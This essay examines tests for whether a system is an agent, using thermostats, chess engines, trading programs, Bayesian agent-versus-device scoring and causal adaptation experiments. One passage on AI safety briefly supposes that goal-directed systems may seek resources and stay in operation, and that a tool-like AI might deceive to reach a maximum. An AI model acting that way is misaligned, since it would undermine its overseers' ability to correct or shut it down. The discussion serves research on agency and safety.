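# Thermostats, Game Engines and Trading Algorithms: Where Tests of Agency Disagree

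## Which tests decide whether a system is an agent?

In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system, such as a person, that acts to achieve a goal. A tool, such as a hammer, serves the goals of its maker or user and has none of its own. Many machines fall somewhere between the two, and the tests that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed for classifying them sometimes give different results.

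Tests of agency can disagree about thermostats and chess engines. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns on a heater when the reading drops below a set value. It acts on the physical world, and it keeps correcting the temperature after someone opens a window. But an ordinary thermostat does not plan, since it contains no estimate of how warm the room will be in an hour. A chess engine plans by working through a very large number of possible continuations before each move and comparing the positions they reach, but its moves affect only the board. Someone who ties agency to acting on the world will lean toward calling the thermostat an agent, while someone who ties it to planning will lean toward the engine. Trading algorithms are difficult to classify for another reason. A firm builds such a program to carry out its orders, which suggests a tool, yet in the market the program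 may hold back, retaliate or mislead in ways that look like strategy.

The word "agent" causes part of the confusion. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) separates two common uses of it, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. An estate agent acts for a client in the second sense, and a trading program may well act for its owner in much the same way. The dispute here is only about the first sense, and what it takes to be one who acts.

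### Two early definitions

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent very broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if "environment" can mean whatever supplies a program's input and takes its output, then every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig might not have minded, since they offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" of what the world contains.

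Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of an agent that would exclude ordinary software. Theirs requires a system to be part of an environment, sense it, and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. They tried this on a payroll program, which reads data and prints checks. It fails because the checks do not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, while one that monitored typing and corrected errors as they occurred might pass. The two spell checkers do nearly the same task but are coupled to their surroundings differently.

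The phrase "its own agenda" narrows this definition less than it seems to. Franklin and Graesser allow that another agent may have designed the agenda in, as happens with most software, which makes it hard to distinguish a program's own agenda from its maker's. They also concede that their class of agents is too large to be very useful without further conditions. The four tests below can be read as proposals for which conditions to add, or for what to examine instead.

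### Four tests

Under the behavioral test, a system is an agent if assuming it has a goal is the best way to predict or explain what it does. The evidence is a record of what the system received, what it did and what followed. The test's best-known proponent is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Laurent Orseau and colleagues later put the idea into statistical form. An outsider can apply this test without examining the system's inner workings, which is a large practical advantage when the code is secret.

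Under the mechanistic test, a system is an agent if it contains certain parts, such as a represented goal, a model of the world or a search over possible actions. The evidence is source code, a circuit diagram or, for a neural network, measurements of its internal activity. In 1995 Barbara Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Stanford, required that an intelligent agent reason to interpret what it perceives and to determine what it does. How much this excludes depends on what counts as reasoning, and Franklin and Graesser point out that a broad reading includes even reflexes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) more precisely requires an "outcome model", a representation of how actions relate to outcomes. This is only one of its three conditions, along with the ability to generate actions toward an objective and the ability to adapt.

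Adaptation can also be a test by itself. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their example is a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably charge a different price. To apply the test, an experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions, gives the system a chance to learn of the change, and observes what it does. A record of ordinary operation may not be enough, because the test concerns conditions that may never have arisen. Kenton and colleagues accept thought experiments where real ones aren't feasible, and they also define the test formally.

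Finally, one can classify a system by what its makers built it to be and do. The evidence for this design-intent test comes from specifications, contracts, internal memos and engineers' testimony. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, an early researcher on software agents, comes close to the test in a 1995 definition of autonomous agents as systems that fulfill the goals or tasks for which they were designed. She also requires that they sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment, so design intent alone does not meet her definition. The test is attractive in law and commerce, where people want to know what a product is for. Its weakness is that a finished machine can do things nobody intended.

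### Policies, action spaces and creation processes

Before applying any of these tests, one has to specify exactly what is being tested, and a few terms from control theory and machine learning help with this.

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. In the simplest kind, which Miehling and colleagues call reactive, the action depends only on the current observation, as when a thermostat turns on the heat only if the temperature is below 19 degrees. A stateful policy uses a summary of the situation that the system has built up from earlier observations, as when a self-driving car brakes according to its estimated position and speed. Two systems can have the same policy but work very differently inside. For example, a gigantic table could list, for every chess position, the move that a certain engine would choose after its search. The table and the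 engine would play identical games, so we could tell them apart only by looking inside them.

A system's action space is the set of outputs it can produce. A thermostat can set a heater's output, while most people have a wide range of physical and verbal actions, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in a series of posts on causality and safe AI. A chess engine can make any legal move in the current position, and a trading program can place, change and cancel orders. The size of the action space is a poor guide to the size of the effects. MacDermott and colleagues treat influence separately, and say that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether only its developers use it or millions of people do. Similarly, a program that can only buy and sell may still move a price that other people depend on.

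Timing also matters, because a system can change during development and stay fixed afterwards. Many AI systems get their policies from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. The policy changes constantly during training, but developers often stop the learning before release, and the policy is then frozen. A frozen policy can look responsive because it still gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule that connects inputs to outputs no longer changes. The same distinction applies to systems that never learned. An engineer may revise a control circuit many times at the workbench, but the circuit the customer gets is fixed.

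A policy's creation process is the training, design or selection that produced it. This process matters because a system may appear well fitted to a goal when all of the fitting happened earlier, during its creation. Kenton and colleagues hold that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The answer to "would it adapt?" can therefore change if one counts the training program or the engineers as part of the system, along with the finished device. The design-intent test differs because it already takes its evidence from the creation process.

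### Why the classification matters in AI safety

Researchers concerned about advanced AI worry particularly about systems that pursue goals. Kenton and colleagues give two standard reasons: goal-directed behavior can go badly wrong in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and acquiring resources and staying in operation may help a system achieve almost any goal. If some AI systems are tools without goals, they may lack these dangers. The best-known version of this idea appears in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He thought the charity had neglected the difference between tool AI and agent AI.

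Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best, leaving the user free to ignore it. He thought other programs, including the chess engine Rybka, worked the same way. In his description, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. A tool then shows the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Because a tool has no instruction to bring about the maximum, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone to do so, although it might well misread a question. He also acknowledged that one could easily argue the opposite from behavior alone, since one can fit a utility function (a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is) to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. His distinction therefore depends on a program's internals, specifically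 on what happens after the calculation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same charity, had earlier argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because finding a good answer among all possible ones already takes demanding optimization. Karnofsky cites this argument but found it vague, and replied that ordinary software seems to manage without such goals. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) then reclassified the proposed systems as planning "Oracles", the usual name for AI systems that answer questions. The main question is whether searching for the best action is itself pursuing a goal, or becomes that only when something executes the result. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, one reader made the more practical objection that speed and capability give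 people strong incentives to let machines act, and listed high-frequency trading algorithms among the examples.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends a proposal similar to the tool proposal but larger in scale. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, with agents as one class of product among others. His main example is a translation system, which could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry and still only turn one text into another. Drexler sees little to gain from modeling such a system as an agent with preferences about the future of the world. He distinguishes a system from the process that creates it, since a learning algorithm can produce systems that do not contain the algorithm. He acknowledges that services can be harmful and devotes a chapter to their risks. But part of his case for safety,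 like Karnofsky's, depends on classifying systems as something other than agents, so that part is in doubt when the tests disagree about a system.

### What a test case can show

The simplest use of a test case is to show that a test is too broad. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, and a test that considers only what a system actually does may class it as an agent. Hardly anyone accepts that result, so the rock counts against the test. The payroll program counts against Russell and Norvig's definition in the same way.

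A case can also show that a test is too narrow. Franklin and Graesser discuss a 1991 definition by José Brustoloni, who limited agents to systems capable of autonomous, purposeful action in the real world. This excludes all software agents. Someone who studies software agents will take this as a refutation, but someone who thinks that only physical action matters will think the exclusion is correct. A case can therefore refute a test only for people who already agree about the case. People agree about the rock, but not about thermostats, chess engines or trading programs. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition in their survey grew out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted the same about their own.

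Disputed cases can also show that two tests measure different things. Suppose a route planner works from a fixed table of best routes and receives traffic reports but cannot use them. For years, the assumption that it aims at short journeys predicts its suggestions very well. Then a bridge closes, and the planner keeps sending drivers there despite the reports. The findings that the goal predicted the planner's behavior and that the planner did not adapt are both correct. More data would not reconcile them, because predictability in familiar conditions and response to new ones are separate properties. A driver who wants to know what the planner will suggest tomorrow morning needs the record of its behavior, while an engineer who wants to know what it will do after an earthquake needs to see how it responds to an intervention that changes its conditions.

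## Does a thermostat pursue a goal or only react?

A thermostat is the usual example of a feedback controller, a device that measures a quantity and acts to bring it back to a set value. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, describes a very simple thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is.

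Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 19, the thermostat switches the furnace on. The furnace warms the air, which warms the thermostat's sensor. At 21 degrees the thermostat switches the furnace off, the room loses heat through its walls, and the cycle repeats. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster and the furnace comes on sooner, although the thermostat doesn't detect the window.

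The thermostat's output changes its later input, unlike the payroll program's. The thermostat also has a very small memory, because the position of its switch records which limit the temperature reached last. At exactly 20 degrees, the furnace may therefore be on or off. Cybernetics, the postwar study of control in animals and machines, treated purpose as feedback of roughly this kind. But a complete description of the policy need not mention a purpose: the furnace turns on at 19 degrees or below, turns off at 21 or above, and stays as it is in between.

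### McCarthy and Searle on a thermostat's beliefs

McCarthy thought it was legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not think it had opinions about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or beliefs about its own beliefs. The three beliefs meet most of his conditions for ascribing beliefs, since they are consistent, arise from observation and lead to action that serves the goal, but the thermostat does not reason.

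McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. An ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that people can understand a thermostat without giving it beliefs, so the benefit there is modest. It was larger for the heating system in his own house. When the upstairs became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Mental terms could describe the actual fault as well as the two he had suspected.

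In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle took this as a sign that something had gone wrong with the theory. He held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this point without argument, but he did argue that accepting McCarthy's claim would defeat the purpose of a science of mind. Such a science should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and it can't if "the mind is everywhere". He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that "the hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for beliefs like these. He thought we naturally describe tools such as thermostats with metaphors drawn from our own minds because tools are extensions of our purposes.

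McCarthy thought that Searle had misunderstood him. His reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980), denied that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs is useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, and where the beliefs satisfy certain axioms. His example is telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child learns something true about the furnace through familiar concepts. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with empty sets or sets of one, but a number system that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

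McCarthy is right that his view does not put minds everywhere, since he had already noted that cars are more complicated than thermostats and yet hard to describe in terms of beliefs or goals. But his reply does not answer Searle's main objection. The candle example shows that describing a thermostat as having beliefs can convey information about it, and Searle never denied that metaphors do this. The disagreement may matter less for agency than it seems, because the capacity for anxious or superstitious beliefs is a great deal to demand of something that merely pursues a goal. One could agree with Searle that thermostats have no minds and still ask whether they are agents. Searle's remark about tools is more relevant to that question, since it suggests that any goal we find in the thermostat is really ours.

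### What a thermostat's goal would be about

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that really having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He compares this stance with two others. From the physical stance, one predicts a system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what it was built to do and predicts, for example, that an alarm clock will ring at the hour set on its dial.

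This definition seems to let in far too much. Dennett raises the case of a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Treating the lectern this way correctly predicts that it will not move. He excludes it because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to match, so the prediction adds nothing. A thermostat is a closer case. Dennett says treating it as a believer is a handy and largely harmless crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, but engineers understand how it works without this.

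Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, "going along with the gag", and then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can attribute to the mechanism itself only something like "A is too F, so do K", with the letters left unspecified. Its goal is therefore very abstract. The description includes warmth only because the installer attached the device to a heat sensor and a boiler.

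Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to recognize shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. No one could attach this thermostat to a train and expect it to work, because its internal states now fit very few situations other than keeping a room warm. At that point, Dennett says, we credit it with beliefs about heat and about this very room. He insists there is "no magic moment" on the way from the simple device to the elaborate one, or from there to us.

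In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, written before the essay appeared in print, McCarthy (1979) argued that Dennett still asked for too much. He compared requiring such complete sets of beliefs and desires to starting the number system at 2 in order to convince skeptics that numbers are useful. He also pointed out that what people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of beliefs and goals, even if the people who repair it think in terms of design and physics.

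Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who counted himself in Dennett's camp, raised an objection in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He proposes a "unity condition", under which one may explain behavior by wants and thoughts only if this brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one response account for everything it does, so there is no need to say that it wants food. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many cues, can meet the condition, because getting food may be the only thing those episodes share. Bennett thinks that people resist attributing beliefs to a thermostat because they are sure it is like the first animal. He allows that the condition is a matter of degree, but says that some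 things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

McCarthy observed that thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, while the beliefs he ascribes to them stay much the same from one design to another. Ascribing beliefs therefore unifies thermostats that have little physically in common. This does not meet Bennett's condition, because the on-off rule also ignores the mechanism and unifies them just as well. Both descriptions are more general than one in terms of metal and wiring, but that gives no reason to prefer the goal to the rule. Dennett's improved thermostat does satisfy the condition, because buying fuel and checking the weather stripping have little in common except that both help to keep the room warm.

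### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

If a goal and a rule both describe a system, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can be used to compare which describes it better and by how much. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this approach for a system that receives inputs and returns outputs one step at a time, with an observer who sees only these inputs and outputs.

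The observer has two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis is an input-output rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output based on what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal, written as a function that the system optimizes, and a model of the environment. From these the observer works out which actions would best serve the goal and expects the system to choose them, with occasional mistakes.

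Each hypothesis assigns some probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. The observer averages these probabilities within each family, giving more weight to hypotheses that seemed more plausible at the start. If M_d is the average for devices and M_g the average for agents, and the observer began by considering the two families equally likely, then

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

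In the most general version, a hypothesis ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. A short goal that predicts the outputs well therefore ends up with more weight than a long rule that predicts them equally well. This is close to Bennett's condition, and the saving in length measures how much a goal unifies. An entirely reactive system can also score as an agent, and Orseau and colleagues give the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an example.

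### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They could make the triangle follow any path and then calculate whether a device or an agent described that path better.

The devices in this experiment choose a move based on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, and over 10^14 rules assign one move to each. The calculation also allows for devices that follow their rule imperfectly. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the calculation finds the moves that reach the balloon fastest from every position, then averages over different rates of error.

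The scores in the table are negative logarithms of the path's probability under each family, so lower is better. The path is about 2.7 times as probable under a family that scores one point lower.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
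| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favors an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. The roundabout route still counts as an agent's, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching that balloon at all. Random movement fits both the agent and device families badly, but the formula has no third option, so it assigns a 92% probability to a device.

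The path that changes direction shows how much the verdict can depend on the observer's assumptions. The agent score of 30.30 comes from a version of the test that lets an agent switch goals occasionally, and the verdict is that the triangle is almost certainly an agent. If the agent can't switch goals, the same moves get an agent score of 92.14, far worse than the device score, and the verdict becomes almost certainly a device.

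In another run, the triangle follows the walls, turning whenever it meets one, and the test classifies it as a device. This path is the one most like a thermostat's behavior. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think the temptation fades once one notices the simple rule. However, the four goals in the experiment were all balloons, so the calculation never compared the rule with a goal of avoiding walls, which is the comparison one would want for a thermostat.

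These experiments show that the method gives sensible answers on simple paths, but not that it can recognize agents in general. Orseau and colleagues suggest studying how well its answers match human judgment.

### The thermostat on a knife edge

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat informally but did not run the test on one. They cite a 2009 essay in which Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. They place it on a "knife edge" because it is about equally simple to describe it as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting or as an agent that makes sure the temperature is close to the setting.

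Some invented numbers illustrate what this means for the formula. Suppose that both descriptions predict the thermostat's behavior equally well, and that the rule takes 12 bits to write down and the goal 13. The weights are then 2^−12 and 2^−13, and since the predictions are equally good they cancel out:

P(agent) = 2^−13 / (2^−13 + 2^−12) = 1/3

If the goal took 12 bits to describe, the probability would be 1/2, and if it took 11, it would be 2/3. One more bit than in the original example would lower it to 1/5. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a slightly different choice of vocabulary could change the conclusion.

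More data would not settle the question if two descriptions of a thermostat predict the same switching. After a year of readings, the probability would still be 1/3, as it was after the first evening. In the gridworld, evidence accumulates with every step because the two families predict different moves.

The agent and device accounts of a thermostat make equal predictions only if the supposed agent knows almost nothing. Radiators stay hot for a while after the furnace stops, so an agent that knew this and was trying to keep the room close to 20 degrees would switch the furnace off early. A simple thermostat doesn't, and the room becomes too warm. An observer who assumes the agent has a good model of the house will count this as a repeated mistake, which favors the device account, but one who assumes it knows only that heating makes rooms warmer will not. The framework allows for agents with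 imperfect models, so either assumption is possible, though the second is closer to Dennett's advice to attribute to a system only the relevant truths that its experience has made available to it.

### How much depends on the observer

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The thermostat's goal might be shorter to write than its rule in a programming language with a built-in command for keeping one quantity close to another, but the rule would probably be shorter in a language that has only "if" and "then". Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a system whose description runs to thousands of bits. A thermostat's description is so short that the translation could easily be longer than everything else combined.

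A second difficulty arises if the observer considers every possible program as a device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the devices would then include an "interpreter" for agents, a program that takes a goal, works out the best actions and performs them. If the interpreter is c bits long, describing an agent as a device takes at most c more bits than describing it as an agent, so the odds in favor of an agent can't exceed 2^c to 1, however long the record. A 100-bit interpreter would still allow overwhelming odds. But in a language where planning is a built-in command and c is close to zero, P(agent) could never rise much above 1/2, even for a system that planned very well.

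Orseau and colleagues suggest using a "speed prior", which also takes into account how long a program needs to run. Planning usually requires a lot of computation, so a device program that imitates an agent gets a lower weight. But the framework doesn't count the computation that agent hypotheses use for planning, and if any device can also be represented as an agent, everything may be classified as one. To compensate, they propose a penalty on goals, for example by counting their length twice. This is a large correction for something as simple as a thermostat. If all 13 bits in the illustration describe the goal, and we ignore the little time the rule needs to run, the weights become 2^−26 and 2^−12, and P(agent) falls from 1/3 to about 1 in 16,000, even though the thermostat and its behavior are the same.

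Orseau and colleagues do not regard dependence on the observer as a flaw. They call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge, and they suggest priors that account for the observer's limited computing power. They also argue that a bias in the starting weights quickly loses its influence on predictions as the record grows. This is a good answer when the hypotheses make different predictions, but it does not help to choose between two descriptions that always make the same ones.

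Dennett is less willing to let the verdict depend on the observer, and thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. His solution is that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett and AI safety, combines the two views. It reads Dennett as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. For a thermostat, this means that the child with the candle and the engineer can both be right about which description serves them better.

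### The behavioral verdict

A simple thermostat narrowly fails the behavioral test for agency. The on-off rule predicts its switching at least as well as the goal does. The rule also predicts that the room will get too warm before the furnace stops, while the goal predicts this only if we assume the thermostat knows almost nothing about heating. Bennett's condition also suggests that the thermostat is not an agent, because a single rule covers all of its behavior.

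This verdict is tentative, because no one in this debate has measured the two descriptions of a real thermostat, and a small change of language or starting weights could reverse the result. The verdict is firmer for devices that can do more. If a thermostat also bought fuel and sealed drafts, describing it by rules would take a long list of unrelated ones, while describing its goal would take hardly more words than before, so the behavioral test would class it as an agent for most observers.

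## Can a thermostat be an agent if it cannot adapt?

If a thermostat that follows a rule and one that pursues a temperature would switch the furnace at the same moments, we can't tell them apart from a year of ordinary readings. The adaptation test avoids this problem by changing what the furnace does and giving the system a chance to detect the change. Kenton and colleagues make the test precise with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B even when everything else stays fixed.

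### A mouse on ice

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

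A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when it is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives only 0.30, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right.

The diagram for this example has two layers. The object-level variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on the others in every trial. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the cheese outcome and the mouse's policy for the choice.

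An experimenter can intervene on either layer. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial, after it has settled on a policy, is a post-policy intervention, and the mouse cannot take it into account. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism for all trials and lets the mouse learn of the change before it settles on a policy. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse will switch to going left. It will also switch if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because a mouse that chooses left will then usually end up on the right. Only pre-policy interventions can reveal an agent, because post-policy interventions give the system no chance to adapt.

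These experiments put arrows from p and q to the mouse's policy. The arrows run against the order of events, since the choice comes before the position and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues look for this pattern, in which how an outcome comes about affects the rule for an earlier action.

The test must also separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. An arrow is "terminal" if it remains when the outcome no longer affects anything further on, and disappears when the action no longer affects anything. The arrow from q meets both conditions. A terminal arrow marks the outcome it comes from as a goal and the action it leads to as an agent's decision.

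Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right diagram under certain assumptions. For example, agents must always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones, and the experimenter must be able to set the mechanisms freely. Real mice do not choose this reliably. In an online discussion of the work, one co-author said that its main value does not depend on anyone running the experiment, because knowing that someone could run it in principle already makes arguments about agency clearer.

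### The reversed heater

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that its heater starts to cool the room. If the thermostat's rule is "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise" and the room starts at 19, the thermostat turns the heater on and the temperature falls to 18. That is still below 20, so the heater stays on, and the room gets colder until the heater can't cool it any further. The rule stays the same however long this goes on, so there is no arrow from the heater's effect to the thermostat's policy, and the thermostat fails the test.

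The thermostat used to switch on and off and now runs without stopping, but this change is weak evidence that it adapted, because the same rule produced both patterns and the new one takes the room further from 20 degrees.

A better reply is that the thermostat responds to its dial. If the owner turns the dial to 22, the rule becomes "on below 22", which looks like adapting to a new goal. The second check for a terminal arrow shows that the dial is only another input. If someone disconnects the heater, turning the dial still moves the switching point, even though the thermostat can no longer affect the room. An agent in the sense of Kenton and colleagues would then have no reason to change its policy.

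The reversed heater also helps separate the two descriptions that the behavioral test could hardly distinguish. The on-off rule predicts exactly what the thermostat does in the freezing room. The goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees predicts it only if we assume the thermostat still believes the heater warms the room, which is hard to defend after weeks of contrary evidence.

The answer changes if we count the designers as part of the system. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on above 20 degrees. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. A frozen policy passes the test only when combined with its training process, because training in a different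 environment would have produced a different policy.

### A controller that learns what the heater does

A small addition lets the device pass without its designers. Imagine a self-tuning controller that adjusts its own rule by changing a plus or minus sign stored in its memory. With a plus, it turns the heater on below 20 degrees, and with a minus, above 20. Once a day it runs the heater for ten minutes, leaves it off for ten, and compares how the temperature changed. If the two changes differ by less than a tenth of a degree, it keeps the current sign. Otherwise, it stores a plus if the room warmed more or cooled less with the heater on, and a minus if not.

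Suppose the heater reverses on a winter night and starts cooling the room. The room loses 0.2 degrees in ten minutes with the heater off and 1.0 degree with it on. The controller stores a minus sign for the heater's effect and leaves the heater off while the room is cold. It still can't warm the room with this equipment, but it no longer makes the room colder, and in summer it would work as an air conditioner. The controller changed its rule because the effect of its action changed, so it passes the adaptation test by itself.

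The comparison with the heater off is essential. A cruder controller might check only whether the room warmed while the heater was on. If the heater were disconnected, this controller would store a minus on cold nights and a plus on sunny mornings. Its policy would keep changing even though its actions did nothing, so it would fail the second check for a terminal arrow. A controller that made the comparison would measure no difference between on and off, so it would keep its sign.

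One stored sign and a daily experiment can turn a device into an agent under a yes-or-no test, which may seem odd. MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original test, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many kinds of change it can handle, and whether it can take on different goals. The self-tuning controller would score only a little above the thermostat, because it handles one kind of change, up to a day late, and would be useless if someone connected it to a humidifier. The yes-or-no verdict therefore exaggerates the difference between the two devices.

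A more serious difficulty is that whether the controller adapts depends on what counts as its policy. The program's instructions for comparing temperatures and storing a sign are as fixed as the thermostat's rule. The controller therefore doesn't adapt if its policy is the whole program, but it does if its policy is the current on-off rule. A commenter in the online discussion similarly objected that physical systems have no built-in division between policies and everything else.

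Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of repeated trials, with a policy that can change only between trials. This works for the controller, which has a natural trial of one day, but less well for people. Roman Leventov, another critic in the discussion, pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event. The ordinary thermostat is an easy case, because no way of dividing it produces a rule that improves after the heater reverses.

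### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues argue that their adaptation test improves on tests based on compression, or short descriptions, such as Orseau and colleagues' test. One of the two faults they find in compression tests is that a system with very few possible behaviors leaves nothing to compress. The mouse chooses once between left and right, and no goal is shorter to state than "right". The adaptation test still works because even this simple policy can change when the cheese moves.

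The compression test's other fault is that it considers only what a system actually does, as the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe shows. In a wider pipe, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow around it, so it fails the adaptation test. A compression test might still classify the rock correctly, since "it stays where it is" is also a very short description. But it would not use our reason for denying that the rock is trying to block anything, which is that the rock fits the pipe by accident.

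But if a plumber picked the rock out of a heap because it fit the pipe, he would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe. The rock and the plumber together then pass the adaptation test, just as the thermostat and its designer do. The test still excludes a rock that landed in the pipe by accident, because the river that shaped it would have produced the same rock whatever the pipe's width. Two identical rocks in identical pipes can therefore get different results, depending on how they got there.

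This is partly reasonable, since there is a reason for the size of the chosen rock and none for the size of the accidental one. But the reason is the plumber's. If the pipe widens after he has gone home, the rock will not adjust to stop the leak. He would look for another rock if the first one crumbled while he was still there. The plumber and the rock together pass the test only because the plumber would pass it without the rock.

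### Where to draw the boundary

One could draw the agent's boundary around the smallest part that still adapts in pursuit of the goal when the rest can't change. For the thermostat and its designer, that part is the designer. For the self-tuning controller, it is nearly the whole device, because the comparison needs the sensor, the memory and the switch.

Another example from Kenton and colleagues shows why this rule has to mention the goal. Some reinforcement learning systems combine a "critic", which learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, with an "actor", which learns to choose the actions the critic rates most highly. Modeled separately, the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ratings, and neither aims at reward. Together they do pursue reward, which someone who looked only at the smallest adapting part would miss.

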